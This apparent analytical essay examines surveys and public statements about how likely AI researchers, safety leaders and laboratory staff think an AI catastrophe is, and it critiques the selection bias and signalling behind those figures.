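Respondents' average prediction of their colleagues' views on catastrophe was only one percentage point off, so in 2022 NLP researchers as a group did not underestimate how worried their colleagues were. They misjudged the field badly on other subjects. They thought almost half of their colleagues believed that scale would solve everything, when only about one in six did. They also underestimated how many doubted the value of the field's research. The team suggests this may be because critics are less likely to voice such views publicly.

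The average prediction was accurate, but individual predictions were poor. Across the whole survey, they missed by roughly 19 to 21 points on average, partly because people chose from ranges 20 points wide. An accurate average could also hide a difference between those who agreed and those who disagreed. If the 36 percent who agreed had predicted 25 percent agreement and the other 64 percent had predicted 44, the average would still be about 37 percent, even though the worried researchers had underestimated how many others shared their concern. Comparing the two groups' predictions would show whether the worried researchers felt isolated.

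The match may also be partly luck. Respondents predicted 38 percent agreement that explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems, and 36 percent agreement that most research on explainable models is on the wrong track. Actual agreement was 50 percent in both cases. People may just predict a figure in the high thirties for a claim that sounds like a minority opinion, and that figure happened to be right for catastrophe.

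The 36 percent is hard to interpret. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so Michael's team thinks the figure understates serious concern about AI's harms. That is reasonable for harms in general, but this report concerns belief in catastrophe, which those respondents declined to call plausible. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum summary of the results, adds that people read the statement in very different ways. Some imagined a program failing in an unfamiliar situation and launching weapons, which would not require a superhuman machine.

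Agreement was also higher among women (46 percent) and among people who identified as part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53 percent). The team suggests that this pessimism may come from the harm AI systems already do to these groups. In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, women tended to expect less extreme outcomes than men. Some of the concern in the NLP survey may therefore be distrust of the people who deploy AI rather than fear of losing control of it.

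Michael and colleagues also warn that their results probably lie somewhere between what respondents believe and what they want to signal. A respondent may disagree with a statement because it sounds like a rival camp's slogan. This could happen in any survey, including ESPAI, because anonymous respondents are protected from the consequences of an unpopular answer but may still want to take a side.

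The survey is weak evidence against pluralistic ignorance about AI catastrophe. It covers one branch of AI, under-represents Asia and predates most of the public debate. Its respondents spent a lot of time on Twitter, so they may have known their colleagues' opinions better than the average author does. AI Impacts could test for pluralistic ignorance in its own sample by adding a question about what share of the other respondents will put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or higher. If the true share were 50 percent and the respondents in that half predicted 20, many worried researchers would be overestimating how unusual they are.

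### How people who specialise in the risk compare

Public estimates often come from people who work to prevent catastrophe. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees and published the answers of 59 who had agreed to share them. The median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent.

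Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of ordinary authors' answers in the December 2024 ESPAI. The table compares these answers with those of the summit leaders and the self-selected Harvard audience described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, 2024 | 1% | 10% | 25% | 18% |
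| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 14% | 25% | 50% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the event, 2026 | – | about 50% | – | 50.5% |

A quarter of ESPAI respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or less, while the lowest answer among the safety leaders was 5 percent. The leaders include almost no one who dismisses the risk, since people who see little chance of catastrophe are unlikely to make a career of preventing it. Using the leaders' median for the whole field would overstate the typical researcher's estimate by a factor of 2.5.

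The groups overlap at the other end. The median safety leader and the ESPAI respondent at the upper quartile both gave 25 percent, so about a quarter of the researchers who answered AI Impacts were at least as worried, by this measure, as a typical leader of the AI safety movement. The same share of the nearly 20,000 people on the list would be about 5,000. If people who gave such high answers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the number would be about 3,000. Either number is far larger than the group of people known for warning about AI.

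The two questions differed. The summit question didn't name AI as the cause, so respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which would raise the estimate. The 2100 deadline would lower the estimate. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so the higher figure doesn't mean these leaders expect everyone to die. The leaders also expected powerful AI sooner. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of machines that can automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033, while ESPAI respondents gave 2042 for a more demanding definition.

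The published figures also reflect several stages of selection. The organisers chose whom to invite, some invited people presumably stayed away, and the figures exclude everyone who did not consent. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and that some attendees had read essays promoting those ideas before answering. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for such views but thought the essays had less influence than the critic supposed. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so the figure a newspaper prints could depend heavily on which "AI safety expert" it quotes.

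### What laboratory staff say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post partly reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He said that he heard the same people express fear in private.

If Coxon is right, newspaper quotations understate the concern of some of the people who run these companies. But his claim is second-hand, since he was describing other people's conversations, and in the published excerpts he names no one and doesn't say how many people he means. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, but that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".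 By his account, then, many OpenAI employees are not especially worried.

Some executives have also been frank. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The low end of his range is the ESPAI median. An executive who tells reporters this and is more worried in private would be more worried than most of the surveyed researchers.

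Executives have reasons both to understate and to exaggerate the danger. Those who are raising money or trying to keep staff calm may understate it. The Los Angeles Times reports a suspicion that the largest companies stress the danger because they want regulation that would hinder new competitors. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. His resignation makes that denial somewhat more credible, but it doesn't show what his former colleagues believe.

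Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. ESPAI's general question has no ten-year limit and includes outcomes with survivors, so his overall probability of catastrophe is presumably higher. IBTimes Australia adds that he considered the extinction risk from present chatbots low and was worried about AI systems that improve themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. This is only his impression, but a company could check it with a short anonymous poll.

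SMARTmania reports that in interviews filmed by Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". Christiano defended the 2023 ESPAI against the charge of serious nonresponse bias.

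Most of these people work on AI safety, so their views are a poor guide to those of colleagues who build products or run data centres. People who have worked inside a laboratory don't always agree either. Heidy Khlaaf, whom Scripps News identifies as a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the extinction claims can't be falsified.

Zeteo says that Coxon's post prompted a series of warnings from people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Pluralistic ignorance would produce this pattern, because one public statement makes it easier for other worried people to speak by showing them that they aren't alone. But a post with 24 million views also leads reporters to look for more people who agree with it. The statements don't show which happened, or how many employees read the post and disagreed.

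### Why signatures are weaker evidence than a sample

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some of the companies' co-founders, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Los Angeles Times, it urges the US government to coordinate a global slowdown so that companies can develop AI more safely. More than 1,100 employees signed it, making it by far the largest piece of public evidence about the views of laboratory staff.

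The number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees signed or why the rest didn't. If the companies had 15,000 employees in total, 1,100 signatures would be about 7 percent, and the other 93 percent may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never opened the email. Signing also doesn't show how likely an employee thinks extinction is. One employee could sign because of job losses or the hacking incidents while thinking extinction very unlikely. Another could give extinction a 20 percent chance and refuse to sign because they distrust the government or expect China to ignore a slowdown.

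The 2023 statement mentions extinction but has the same weakness. A person who puts the risk at 1 percent could reasonably call reducing it a global priority, because so many lives are at stake. *An International Agreement* nevertheless cites the statement's signatories in support of a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its other evidence is Yoshua Bengio's personal estimate of 20 percent and the 38 percent of 2023 ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Signatures and one scientist's estimate can't establish a consensus, and 38 percent is a minority of respondents.

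People may also give different estimates when their names are attached. One commenter on an earlier forum survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, guessed that publicity and attribution might select for lower estimates, though only as one of several small effects. AI Impacts could test for this by asking a random half of its respondents, before they enter an estimate, for permission to publish it under their name. If that half gave lower estimates, public estimates would understate private concern, as Coxon claims.

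The testimony is still useful because it covers laboratory staff, many of whom ESPAI probably misses, and because it is more recent. Coxon, Hubinger and the letter's signatories had seen at least some of the 2026 security incidents, which ESPAI's newest respondents had not. If concern has risen sharply inside the laboratories since December 2024, it would appear first in these statements.

A sample of laboratory staff would be better evidence than either. If a company asked 200 randomly chosen employees ESPAI's general question, and nearly all of them answered anonymously, the share giving a probability of at least 10 percent would be accurate to within about 7 points. The company could also compare senior staff with junior staff and safety teams with everyone else. These results would replace Marks's impression with measured data.

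Until then, outsiders can infer only a little about employees' beliefs from the fact that they did not sign. Suppose that half of the hypothetical 15,000 employees give catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance and that all 1,100 signatories come from that half. About 15 percent of the concerned employees would then have signed, a much higher rate of speaking out than among conference authors. Yet 6,400 of the 13,900 who did not sign, or 46 percent, would also be concerned, compared with 50 percent of all employees.
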